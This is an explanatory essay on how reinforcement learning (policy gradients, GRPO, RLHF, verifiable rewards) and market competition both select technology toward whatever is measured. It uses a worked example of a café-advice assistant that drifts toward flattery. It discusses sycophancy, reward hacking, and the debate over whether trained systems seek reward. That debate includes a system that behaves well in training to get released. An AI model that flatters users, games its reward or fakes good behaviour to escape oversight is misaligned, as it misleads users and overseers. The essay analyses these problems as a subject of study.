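# How reinforcement learning and market competition shape technology toward what its developers measure

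## Objectives, measures and selection

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Companies use it to train chatbots, among many other systems. Market competition works on a larger scale and nobody is in charge of it, but it selects in a similar way. Products that win users or revenue grow and rivals copy them, while products that win neither tend to disappear. Both processes depend on a measure, such as ratings, sales or hours of use, and over time the technology comes to fit that measure.

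That can do harm because the count often does not reflect what people want from the technology. The reasons for this are easy to confuse with one another.

### What the developer wants, what it counts, and what is good for users

A *developer's objective* is what the maker of a system wants from it, such as useful answers, revenue or market share. A company can want several of these at once, and it may have trouble saying what it wants. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, treat the use of AI as a case of delegation, like hiring a worker. Whoever delegates has to work out the goal, convey it to the system, and have the system carry it out correctly, and any of these steps can go wrong. In their example of a failure to convey the goal, a man leaving for a party at 11 p.m. tells his phone to "call Jon," meaning his brother Jonathan, and the phone calls his boss.

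A *measure* is the quantity that someone scores in place of the objective, such as thumbs-up ratings, tests passed or minutes spent. Researchers mostly call this a "proxy". *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. The objective is to drive safely and comfortably, and a natural proxy is how closely the car imitates human drivers. But human drivers speed and tailgate, so a car that imitates them more closely is not necessarily safer. The paper counts the training data as part of the proxy, along with the scoring formula, so a car scored only on sunny motorways has a different measure from one scored on city streets in snow, even if the formula is identical.

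*Users' interests*, the hardest of these terms to define, are what would benefit the people who use the system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a system could serve: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their choices suggest they want), ideal preferences, interests or values. Much existing technology relies on revealed preferences because choices are easy to record. But as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes, a person can click on a link without benefiting from it. The preference behind the click may also rest on bad information or be harmful in itself. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that systems that learn from behaviour learn disproportionately from fast emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and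 easier to predict than considered judgements.

Distinguishing what users do from what is good for them does not require an outside judge, because people often regret their own clicks an hour later. Lerman proposes asking users, in surveys that give them room to reflect, and also measuring their wellbeing directly. The survey answers are imperfect measures too. No measure records users' interests as directly as a server log records clicks, so claims about what benefits users will usually be less certain than claims about what they did.

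### Selection and design

*Selection* is any process by which variants that score higher become more common. The variants can be dogs, firms or ways of phrasing an answer. In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published after his death, Price (1995) argued that a single model covering chemical, sociological, genetic and every other kind of selection might lead to a general mathematical theory.

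Unlike deliberate design, selection doesn't require anyone to foresee what a feature will do. It requires only variation, a score, and a way for high scorers to persist or multiply. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin made a related distinction between two kinds of selection in dog breeding. Eminent breeders selected methodically, aiming to produce a new strain. Darwin thought a second kind, which he called unconscious selection, was more important. A man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own, and over centuries this changes the breed even though nobody wished to alter it.

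AI development combines design and selection. Engineers design the training by writing its code and choosing the measure, but the training can produce habits that nobody chose. A company can therefore end up with a flattering assistant even though no one there asked for flattery, and an investigator can infer little about what the training rewarded from the lack of a memo requesting it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a compatible point about *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them. He treats it as a systematic product of training on human ratings, whatever the developer's business model.

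A developer that learns what its measure is producing and keeps the measure has chosen the result and is responsible for it. Similarly, a dog owner who has learned from Darwin that choosing which dogs to breed changes the breed cannot claim he did not know it would change.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process shifts a system or a population toward higher scores. Evolutionary computing, a family of methods that breed candidate solutions to a problem and keep the better ones, has nearly the same concept, called selection pressure. *Pure and Hybrid Evolutionary Computing in Global Optimization of Chemical Structures* (2015) defines it as the degree to which the process favours better individuals. High selection pressure gets results faster, but it makes the population more likely to settle too early on a mediocre solution.

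*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines optimisation pressure in reinforcement learning as λ = exp(−α), where α is the regularisation strength, which limits how strongly a system pursues a high score. The system acts almost at random when α is very large (λ close to 0), and nearly always takes the action with the highest score when α is close to 0 (λ close to 1). In one of the paper's two versions, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total score expected to follow from that action.

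A system chooses between two actions with scores of 1 and 0. At α = 1 (λ ≈ 0.37), it picks the higher-scoring action 73% of the time. At α = 0.2 (λ ≈ 0.82), with the same actions and scores but more pressure, it picks that action more than 99% of the time. The formula does not account for whether the score is worth having.

### Three places where things go wrong

**Measures and objectives.** A school wants its pupils to understand chemistry, so it sets an exam. Marks usually rise with understanding, but Karwowski and colleagues, who use this example, note that pupils with a strong enough incentive may cheat. Cheating raises marks without adding understanding, and the school is among those who lose. The corresponding failure in software is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by a route that the developer did not intend and would reject. Goodhart's law is the tendency of measures to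 become less reliable once people or machines aim at them.

This fault can arise even when everyone involved acts in good faith. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes predictive policing, in which software directs police patrols. The stated objective is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests. Arrests reflect where the police went more than where crimes occurred. Heavily patrolled districts produce more arrests, so the software directs more patrols to them.

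A firm's measure can match its objective exactly while the objective conflicts with users' interests. For example, a financial adviser's firm wants commission income and pays him by commission. When a client asks where to put her savings, he recommends the fund that pays the highest commission. She ends up worse off than she would have been with honest advice, even though nobody has gamed the measure.

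Lange argues that developers of AI assistants have roughly the same relationship to long-term users as advisers and trustees have to clients, and he sorts the measures developers might use by whether they create a conflict of interest. Feedback that tracks benefit to the user creates none. Satisfaction ratings track benefit imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. Measures of engagement (how much people use a product and whether they return) create a conflict when they are tied to retention or revenue, because they give the developer its own stake in how the assistant behaves. A satisfaction rating can also create a conflict if the developer knows that it misleads and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement.

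Under his strict standard, a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the fault lies in the conflict of interest. *Exploiting users* is a narrower charge. It means gaining score or revenue through users' weaknesses or ignorance in a way that harms them. A developer can have a conflict of interest for years without harming any user, so showing that the conflict exists does not by itself show exploitation.

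**Between the parties to a transaction and outsiders.** A bar plays loud music until three in the morning. The owner makes money and the customers enjoy themselves, but the people in the flats upstairs, who were neither asked nor paid, cannot sleep. Economists call such an effect an *externality*, which Korinek and Balwit define as any effect a system has on others without their agreement and without compensation. Externalities can be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits far more people than its maker. Korinek and Balwit want the bad ones weighed properly against what the system is good for, not all reduced to zero.

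They also count the manipulation of customers as an externality, which groups the woman with the savings with the sleepless neighbours. The two cases should be kept apart because a customer can leave the bar for a quieter one, while the neighbours were never its customers. Competition could therefore protect customers, whether or not it does so in practice.

A single measure can leave out several things that matter. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, notes that a social network's engagement score does not count, among other things, users' long-term cognitive health or the welfare of people who never use the network but are harmed by misinformation on it.

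### Getting the measure right is not enough

The commission-paid adviser shows that a system can serve its objective perfectly and still fail the person using it. LaCroix generalizes this by separating the question of whether a system's formal goal captures what somebody wanted from the question of whose goals it serves. He notes that a system with near-perfect performance and full transparency can still serve one group at the expense of others.

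Advice to improve the metric is good only for a developer whose objective users would be glad to see fulfilled. A better exam helps the school, but a better measure of commission income doesn't help the client. It may well hurt her, because the firm will then get more commission out of her savings.

It also means that nobody can diagnose the fault from the system's behaviour alone. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, after which political polarisation rises. They describe two versions of the story, and the software could be identical in both. In one, Mark is dismayed, and the fault is that he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, and the fault is that he is willing to impose that harm on society.

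### An assistant with three ways of replying

Suppose, for example, that someone asks an assistant for feedback on a plan for a café whose takings will never cover the rent. A plain reply says so. A softened reply praises the menu and mentions the rent near the end. A flattering reply calls the plan brilliant. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the assistant uses each style, the share of those replies that earn a thumbs-up, and their value to the user on a scale from 0 to 1.

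| Reply style | Share of replies | Approval rate | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Softened | 30% | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 10% | 0.80 | 0.2 |

Average approval is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.635. The same calculation with the last column gives an average worth of 0.62. Approval is the measure, and worth represents users' interests. A real developer would not have the worth column.

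The premise that user approval can differ from user benefit is plausible. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls approval an imperfect proxy for benefit, and cites research in which several widely used chatbots sometimes matched their stated views to the user's regardless of the truth. The neat opposition between the two columns is invented, since real users sometimes reward bluntness.

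The table does not show what the developer wants. If the developer wants useful answers, the problem is that approval is a poor measure of that objective. If it wants people to come back, and a thumbs-up predicts that they will, then approval is a good measure and the problem is that the developer's objective conflicts with its users' interests. The table also leaves out third parties, such as the cousin who lends the money for the café.

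Competition between companies adds another difficulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes a hypothetical product with privacy protections so strong that users value them but the developer cannot make a living from it. Such a product might be well aligned with everyone it affects, but the market would still remove it, much as training would remove a reply style that users needed but disliked.

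This does not show that users must lose. They may notice bad advice and leave, or ratings may track benefit closely enough, and in either case what scores well would mostly be what helps users. How often that happens is an empirical question. The claim to test is that reinforcement learning and market competition both favour whatever scores well, regardless of who benefits.

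## How reinforcement learning selects behaviour

For reinforcement learning, much of that claim follows from the rule that adjusts the system. The rule contains the system's own probabilities and the scores its actions received, but no term for the people affected by the results.

### One round of training

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, billions of adjustable numbers. The model's rule for choosing replies is called its *policy*.

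Training repeats a short loop. The model receives a prompt and writes several replies, each sampled at random. A person or a program gives each reply a score, called the *reward*. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters so that replies that scored above average become more probable and those that scored below average become less probable. The loop starts again with the updated model. Random sampling is essential because a model that always gave the same reply would leave nothing to choose between.

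Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the family of methods behind this loop and called it REINFORCE. Its central formula, the *policy gradient*, appears in this form in the work of Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*:

∂J/∂θ = E[ r(x, a) × ∂ log π_θ(a | x) / ∂θ ]

Here x is a prompt drawn at random from the training set, and a is the reply, or action. π_θ(a | x) is the probability that the policy π, with parameters θ, gives reply a to prompt x, and r(x, a) is the reward for that reply. J is the policy's average reward, which training is meant to increase. E is an average over prompts and the policy's own replies. ∂/∂θ is how fast something changes as each parameter changes, so ∂ log π_θ(a | x)/∂θ is the direction to move the parameters to make reply a more probable.

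For each sampled reply, the software computes the change to the parameters that would make the reply more probable and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results and moves the parameters a small distance in that direction: θ_new = θ + β × ∂J/∂θ, where β is the step size.

The logarithm makes it practical to estimate the slope of J. J adds up the probability of every possible reply times its reward, and nobody can list every possible reply. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of J can be written as an average over replies drawn from the policy, which a computer can estimate from a handful of samples.

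If all rewards are positive, this formula pushes up the probability of every sampled reply, good or bad, by varying amounts. Practitioners therefore replace r with r − b, where the *baseline* b is usually an estimate of the average reward. This makes the estimate of the update less noisy. It does not change the average update, because probabilities must sum to 1, so an equal push to every reply cancels out. Williams proved that the average update moves the parameters in a direction that raises expected reward, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action.

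His proof concerns only the average. He notes that for one simple learner with two actions, training always ends with the learner choosing a single action every time, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one. He compares this to a random walk that is biased toward one barrier but can still end at the other.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used recent version, samples a group of replies to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four attempts at a maths problem is correct, the correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct, or all four wrong, every attempt gets zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

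### The café assistant after one step

The assistant that commented on the café plan received average approval of 0.635 across its plain, softened and flattering replies. Suppose its policy has one preference score for each style. A *softmax* turns those scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the shares are positive and sum to 1.

For such a policy, the expected change in a style's preference score simplifies to the product of the step size, the style's share, and the difference between its approval and the average. With a step size of 1, the plain style's expected change is 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.635) = −0.021.

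| Reply style | Share before | Approval minus average | Change in preference score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | −0.035 | −0.0210 | 59.3% |
| Softened | 30% | +0.015 | +0.0045 | 30.4% |
| Flattering | 10% | +0.165 | +0.0165 | 10.3% |

The last column is each old share multiplied by e raised to the change, then rescaled so that the shares sum to 100%. Average approval rises from 0.635 to about 0.636. The average worth of a reply to the user, which the calculation does not use, falls from 0.620 to about 0.618.

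Each step is tiny, but training takes many. The softened style becomes more common only for a while. Its approval rate is 0.65, so once flattery has raised the average above that, softened replies start to become less common too, even though users like them as much as before.

A real round is much noisier than the table. At the start, 36% of the assistant's replies are plain ones that get a thumbs-up, and each of them makes the plain style more likely. The plain style's thumbs-downs and the other styles' successes outweigh this effect only slightly, and only on average, so a developer who looked at a few updates could easily miss the trend.

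### Keeping the winners

A simpler method, *rejection fine-tuning*, omits the formula's negative pushes. The software samples several replies to each prompt, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and trains the model to make those more probable. It then repeats the process with the updated model, much as Darwin's pointer-keeper bred from the best of his own dogs.

If the café assistant kept only replies that got a thumbs-up, it would keep 360 plain, 195 softened and 80 flattering replies out of 1,000. A model that copied this mix exactly would flatter 12.6% of the time, up from 10%, and give plain replies 56.7% of the time. Each share is multiplied by its approval rate divided by the average approval rate, a rule biologists call the replicator equation.

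This crude filter works surprisingly well. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, on maths problems with known answers. Its average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with rejection fine-tuning. PPO, an older method that trains a second network to help estimate the baseline, reached 52.5%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. A refined version of rejection fine-tuning, which corrects for training on samples from a slightly outdated policy, reached 56.1%. A smaller Llama model improved similarly, from 13.1% to 25.9% with rejection fine-tuning and to 28.4% with GRPO.

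Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, but GRPO then overtook it. The researchers attribute this to how quickly a model's outputs lose variety when it is trained only on its successful attempts. They also found that most of GRPO's advantage over the basic policy gradient came from ignoring prompts on which every attempt had failed. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. In these experiments, the choice of training samples mattered more than the details of the algorithm.

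### Who or what gives the score

Training can use far more scores than people have time to give. For chatbots, the standard solution is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a reply and returns a single number. Third, they run the reinforcement learning loop with that number as the reward.

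The usual reward model uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores R_A and R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))) under this formula. If A scores 1 point higher than B, people should prefer A in 73% of comparisons, and if it scores 2 points higher, in 88%. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the choices people made. Only the differences between scores matter, so a high score means that people would probably have picked the reply over the alternatives, which may all have been poor.

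The developer wants useful answers, but the reward model predicts the raters' choices, which are themselves a stand-in for usefulness. Lambert calls the result "at best a proxy objective" and notes that training can over-optimise it, which is why developers usually also limit how far the policy may drift from its starting point. An alternative method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it still uses the raters' choices as the measure.

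According to Lambert, much of what RLHF changes is style. He gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one says that the worry is normal and then gives much the same advice. Raters can have good reason to prefer the warmer reply, and a reward model that learns this preference has learned something true about people. But the same network may have trouble telling this warmth from the kind that hides the rent problem.

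For some tasks, a program can check the answer, which removes the need for raters. Training on such checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In the simplest form, given in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check often consists of running tests. *Soft-SVeRL* describes such rewards as reliable and says the model being trained cannot directly manipulate them. That is a fair description of checking the answer to a sum, but a less safe one of software tests, which can be incomplete or wrong.

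DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the approach famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained by GRPO with fixed rules that scored accuracy and format. The company chose this narrower measure over a neural reward model because it was harder to game. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, the company's researchers had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

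Many useful tasks have no answer key, though, so developers have been extending automatic scoring to them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a system that writes research reports. A language model marks each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a rubric specific to the query. The weighted average of these marks is the main part of the reward, with smaller parts for format, citation quality and tool use. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that proposes improvements to how people build language models. Checking a proposal is possible but slow, because someone has to train a model with it. The method therefore bases rewards mostly on predicted gains and uses occasional real experiments to keep the predictor accurate. In both cases the reward is again a model's judgement, so developers partly lose the protection that DeepSeek sought from fixed rules.

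Companies combine these methods. The fullest public descriptions come from developers of open models, because the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their complete recipes. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe he helped write, as training on about a million instructions with answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, first on more than 100,000 filtered examples of reasoning and then with a long run of RLVR. It then used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 samples, fine-tuned the model on a mix of reasoning and general queries, and finished with another round of training that combined automatic checks and reward models.

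By 2026 several developers had moved to training specialist models. They take copies of one model, give each its own fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning in a field such as coding, and then train a final model to imitate all the specialists on text that the final model writes. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten specialists and Kimi K3 used nine, according to Lambert, who adds that laboratories are far from agreeing on the method. The final model can inherit habits from a dozen training runs, each scored differently, so it becomes harder to trace a bad habit to the score that produced it.

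### What the update cannot see

The policy gradient averages over replies that the policy produces, so a reply that never appears receives no reward, however good it is. Suppose the best response to the café owner is to ask whether the landlord would accept a share of the takings instead of fixed rent, and the model asks this once in 10,000 replies. With four samples per prompt, the question appears in about one group in 2,500.

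*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence that this limit matters in practice. Its token-by-token analysis, across several model families and algorithms, found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choices at relatively few points, mostly where the model had been uncertain, and mostly by making tokens it already favoured more likely. The paper then trained models only at those points, on their own earlier attempts and without reinforcement learning, and matched or exceeded the usual results on maths tests with far less computation. It concludes that reinforcement learning of this kind selects among abilities the model already has. The evidence comes from mathematical reasoning, and longer training on other tasks could behave differently. Selection may also make rare behaviours common enough to combine into something new.

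The limit applies to bad behaviour as well. A model does not learn a cheat that it never tries during training, even if the cheat would score perfectly. Training can still change behaviour that was never sampled, because all of a language model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. An assistant that learns to flatter people about cafés may start flattering them about their novels, even if no novel appeared in training.

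Another difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which of many actions led to a reward. Basic policy-gradient methods hardly attempt it. Williams describes his version for longer tasks as "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". GRPO with a single final score does the same across the tokens of a reply. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a proof, makes another that happens to cancel it, and reaches the correct answer, training makes both mistakes more probable, along with the rest of the reply.

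Averaging partly corrects this, because a pointless phrase that is equally common in successes and failures gains about as much credit as it loses. But a phrase that tends to accompany success keeps its credit whether or not it helped. If café owners give thumbs-up to replies that praise the menu and then correctly warn about the rent, training strengthens both the praise and the warning, and developers may not be able to tell from the ratings alone which one the owners valued. Averaging also takes a great many samples, and Williams found his method for longer tasks especially slow.

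Anything the reward leaves out also has no direct effect on the update. Two replies with equal scores get equal treatment, even if one of them costs the user's cousin his savings. Unscored qualities can still change, because they rise or fall with the scored behaviour they accompany. In the example, the assistant's replies became less valuable because flattery happened to score well. A developer can add a neglected quality to the reward, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does with citations, but somebody first has to notice it and find a way to measure it.

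### Whether the system comes to want its reward

In the training loop, reward arrives after the model has acted, as a number in the update. It strengthens whatever computations produced the action, and those computations need not have involved any thought of reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, therefore argues that people misunderstand what reward does when they say, as they often do, that a system trained this way wants reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see how much of that conclusion still holds.

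Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens routines such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about buttons. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it could turn it into a robot that no longer tidies. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward, and he expects reward to be at most a secondary concern for most trained systems.

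Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, wherever that reward lies. Turner responds that these theorems assume the learner explores everything. A person does not become addicted to a drug they have never tried, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

A more serious objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but did not produce people who care about that above all else. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

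This reply works only as long as the task and the reward coincide. Paul Christiano, commenting under the essay, argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select that policy. Lukas Finnveden added that with human ratings, task and reward nearly always differ a little, so a system could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater would like. Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that a system might come to aim at the task early, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change that aim. Other features of training can also favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

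Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, and *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A program that predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest is aiming at reward in a straightforward sense. Chatbots also differ from the robot because a language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards and ratings before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore already have thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not yet analysed that case.

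*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a reply that holds whichever side is right about motives. It treats a motive as a way of predicting what a system will do, without claiming that anything inside the system resembles a human wish. A pattern in the system gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. The essay gives the example of a coding system whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. The highest reward could go to a system that seeks reward, one that has a set of narrow habits, such as passing whatever tests are there and pleasing the reward model, or one that has an unrelated long-term aim and behaves well in order to get released.

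A system motivated only to write correct code would fail any tests that are wrong, so it could not get the top score. A flawed measure therefore works against the motive the developer hoped for, although it does not necessarily eliminate it. The essay predicts that training will stop well short of the best possible score and that habits from the model's earlier training on human text will survive.

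Turner's rubbish-collecting routine fits this account, and the essay uses it as an example. Both sides accept that training favours behaviour that scores well, but they disagree about which motives will accompany it. Rewards alone cannot settle this, because different motives can produce identical behaviour in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the question still matters because these motives can lead to very different actions once the system is in use. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives, which might be the larger influence.

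The café assistant might flatter because it has a habit of praising business plans, or because it works out what each person would approve of and supplies it. Raters who enjoy praise would give both the same thumbs-ups. If a user plainly preferred bluntness, the assistant with the habit would keep praising the menu, while the one that tracks approval would become blunt.

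## How market competition selects products and firms

Nobody chooses the measure of success in a market the way an engineer chose the reward that shaped the café assistant. Customers and investors each decide for their own reasons where to put their money, and firms that take in more than they spend stay in business. Economists have argued since 1950 about how much this process can explain when managers cannot foresee the results of their decisions.

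### Profit without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that a manager who can't see the future can't simply pick the most profitable action, as textbooks assume. Each action could lead to many different profits, and the possible results of different actions overlap. Suppose one plan has a higher average return but might ruin the company, while another is safer but returns less on average. Alchian thought it was nonsense to ask which of the two maximises profit. The manager may have good reasons to prefer one, but she can't derive them from the goal of maximising profit.

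He proposed looking at firms' results instead of their motives. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, however they reached their decisions. This test is easier than the textbook one because a firm has to beat only its actual competitors, which it can do without performing well if they perform worse.

To show how much the test can do without human intelligence, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where traffic will continue, even though the travellers know nothing. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, the traffic moves too, without any traveller changing route. The drivers who are still moving were lucky rather than wise. In Alchian's phrase, the environment has "adopted" them, although they seem to have adapted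 to it.

His prediction is about the whole set of firms, not any one of them. For example, the typical phone app could become more distracting over ten years without any developer making its own app more distracting, if the distracting apps lasted longer than the others.

Survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years. The number of pairs falls with the square root of the time, so a hundred times as long leaves about a tenth as many. Someone who saw only the survivors would probably credit them with skill. Alchian concluded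 that we can't infer anything from a company's surviving for a hundred years until we know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

He believed that real firms copy each other and try things out rather than act at random. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

### Friedman's stronger claim

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise returns, which Alchian had rejected. A business prospers and expands if its owner's decisions happen to match those of a well-informed person seeking the highest return, even if he makes them by habit or on a whim. Otherwise it shrinks, unless it keeps receiving money from outside. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns, however they actually make decisions.

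Readers have disagreed ever since about which of these claims Alchian's article supports. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists praise it for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stay closer to what he wrote. They read Alchian as saying that firms cannot maximise profits, but that economists can still make useful predictions because markets select the firms that best fit their environment.

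Alchian's claim is much weaker than Friedman's. Suppose the best possible design for some product would earn 20% on its costs. Five firms sell designs that earn between 1% and 6%, and three others lose money. Selection removes the three, but no remaining firm earns close to 20%, because none has tried the best design. Similarly, reinforcement learning cannot reward a reply that the model never gives. Alchian's claim is true of this industry, but Friedman's is not. Friedman's claim holds only if firms try enough designs, and competition is harsh enough, that only the best designs last.

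### What firms pass on

Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that selection also needs something lasting to act on. A firm that makes a good decision by accident this year may make a bad one next year, and if its managers don't know why they succeeded, rivals can't learn the reason from them. Firms would then keep earning profits, but their behavior wouldn't improve. Winter added that selection is weak where competition is weak.

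Weak selection is also slow. If well-run firms grow 2% a year faster than other firms, their size relative to those firms takes about 35 years to double. Few technology markets stay the same for that long, so the conditions that favoured the well-run firms may be gone before they dominate.

Edith Penrose distrusted the comparison with biology because animals can't choose their genes, whereas firms consist of people with intentions, who may try to change the environment that is supposed to select them. Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the biology, which was there only to help explain it. He had a point, since the travellers from Chicago in his example leave no offspring. But his reply does not address Penrose's point that firms may change their environment, as a traveller could by building a petrol station on a road that had none, if he were rich enough.

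Winter and Richard Nelson later wrote *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, a firm's *routines* play the role of genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices or deciding that software is ready to ship. Routines outlive the employees who started them, and when a profitable firm expands, its routines govern more of the industry. Firms with disappointing results search for better routines, often by copying a rival.

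Companies copy each other imperfectly because outsiders can see a product more easily than the habits that produced it. A company imitating a popular chatbot may copy its chattiness, even if users came for the accurate answers and merely tolerated the chattiness. Reinforcement learning has the same credit assignment problem, since it can reinforce behavior that accompanied a reward without causing it.

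### How selection reaches technology products

Markets select products most obviously through users' choices. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how this works for AI models. A customer who prefers one company's model adds to that company's revenue, may lead others to choose the model, and helps finance the infrastructure around it. If she likes the model, she buys the next one, and in this sense the model reproduces. According to the post, this selection is likely to favour usefulness and also sycophancy.

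Users choose whole products. Someone who stays with an assistant because it writes good code also helps its flattery persist in the market, whether or not she likes it. User choice therefore has little effect on any single feature unless that feature matters enough to make people switch.

Investment affects which firms survive before profit does. Technology start-ups normally rely on outside money, which Friedman treated as an exception that keeps a failing business going. Investors can cover a start-up's losses for years, and during that time its survival depends on whatever they take as a sign of future profit, such as a rising number of users. Like a reward model's predictions in training, a prediction of profit based on user growth can be wrong.

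Imitation can spread a feature through an industry in months without putting any firm out of business. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that companies often release products that recombine features from several earlier ones, including their competitors'. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, as opposed to inheritance from parents. A developer can therefore keep its independence and good name while its product becomes a copy of a rival's.

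Companies also select among versions of their own products, using A/B tests. A company randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one, compares the two groups on some measure, and keeps the version that scores higher. Suppose 40% of users return within a week to the café assistant's plain version and 41% to a more flattering one. With 10,000 users in each group, that gap is about 1.4 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), so it could easily be luck. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 4.6 times the standard error, and the company can be nearly certain it is real. The companies with the most users can therefore select for differences too small for competitors or users to notice.

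This kind of selection resembles reinforcement learning more than Alchian's market, because someone chose the measure and can be asked why. The measure also covers only a short period. If flattery brings people back this week but makes them stop trusting the assistant two years later, a one-week test records only the return visits.

### Whose objective the market serves

A firm's survival depends on revenue, or on investors' hopes of it, regardless of what its founders wanted to make. For example, suppose two companies sell Spanish lessons for £10 a month. The first founder wants people to learn Spanish, and her users learn it in eight months and cancel. The second wants people to keep paying, so her app uses badges and daily streaks, and her users stay for twenty months. The first company earns £80 from each user and the second earns £200.

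If it costs £90 in advertising to attract one new user, the first company loses £10 on each and the second makes £110. The second can also afford to bid more for advertising space, which raises the first company's costs further. The first founder can charge more, find a cheaper way to reach people, or add streaks. Competition will push her to add the streaks, which moves her product away from her own objective. The second founder doesn't face this conflict because the market rewards what she already wanted.

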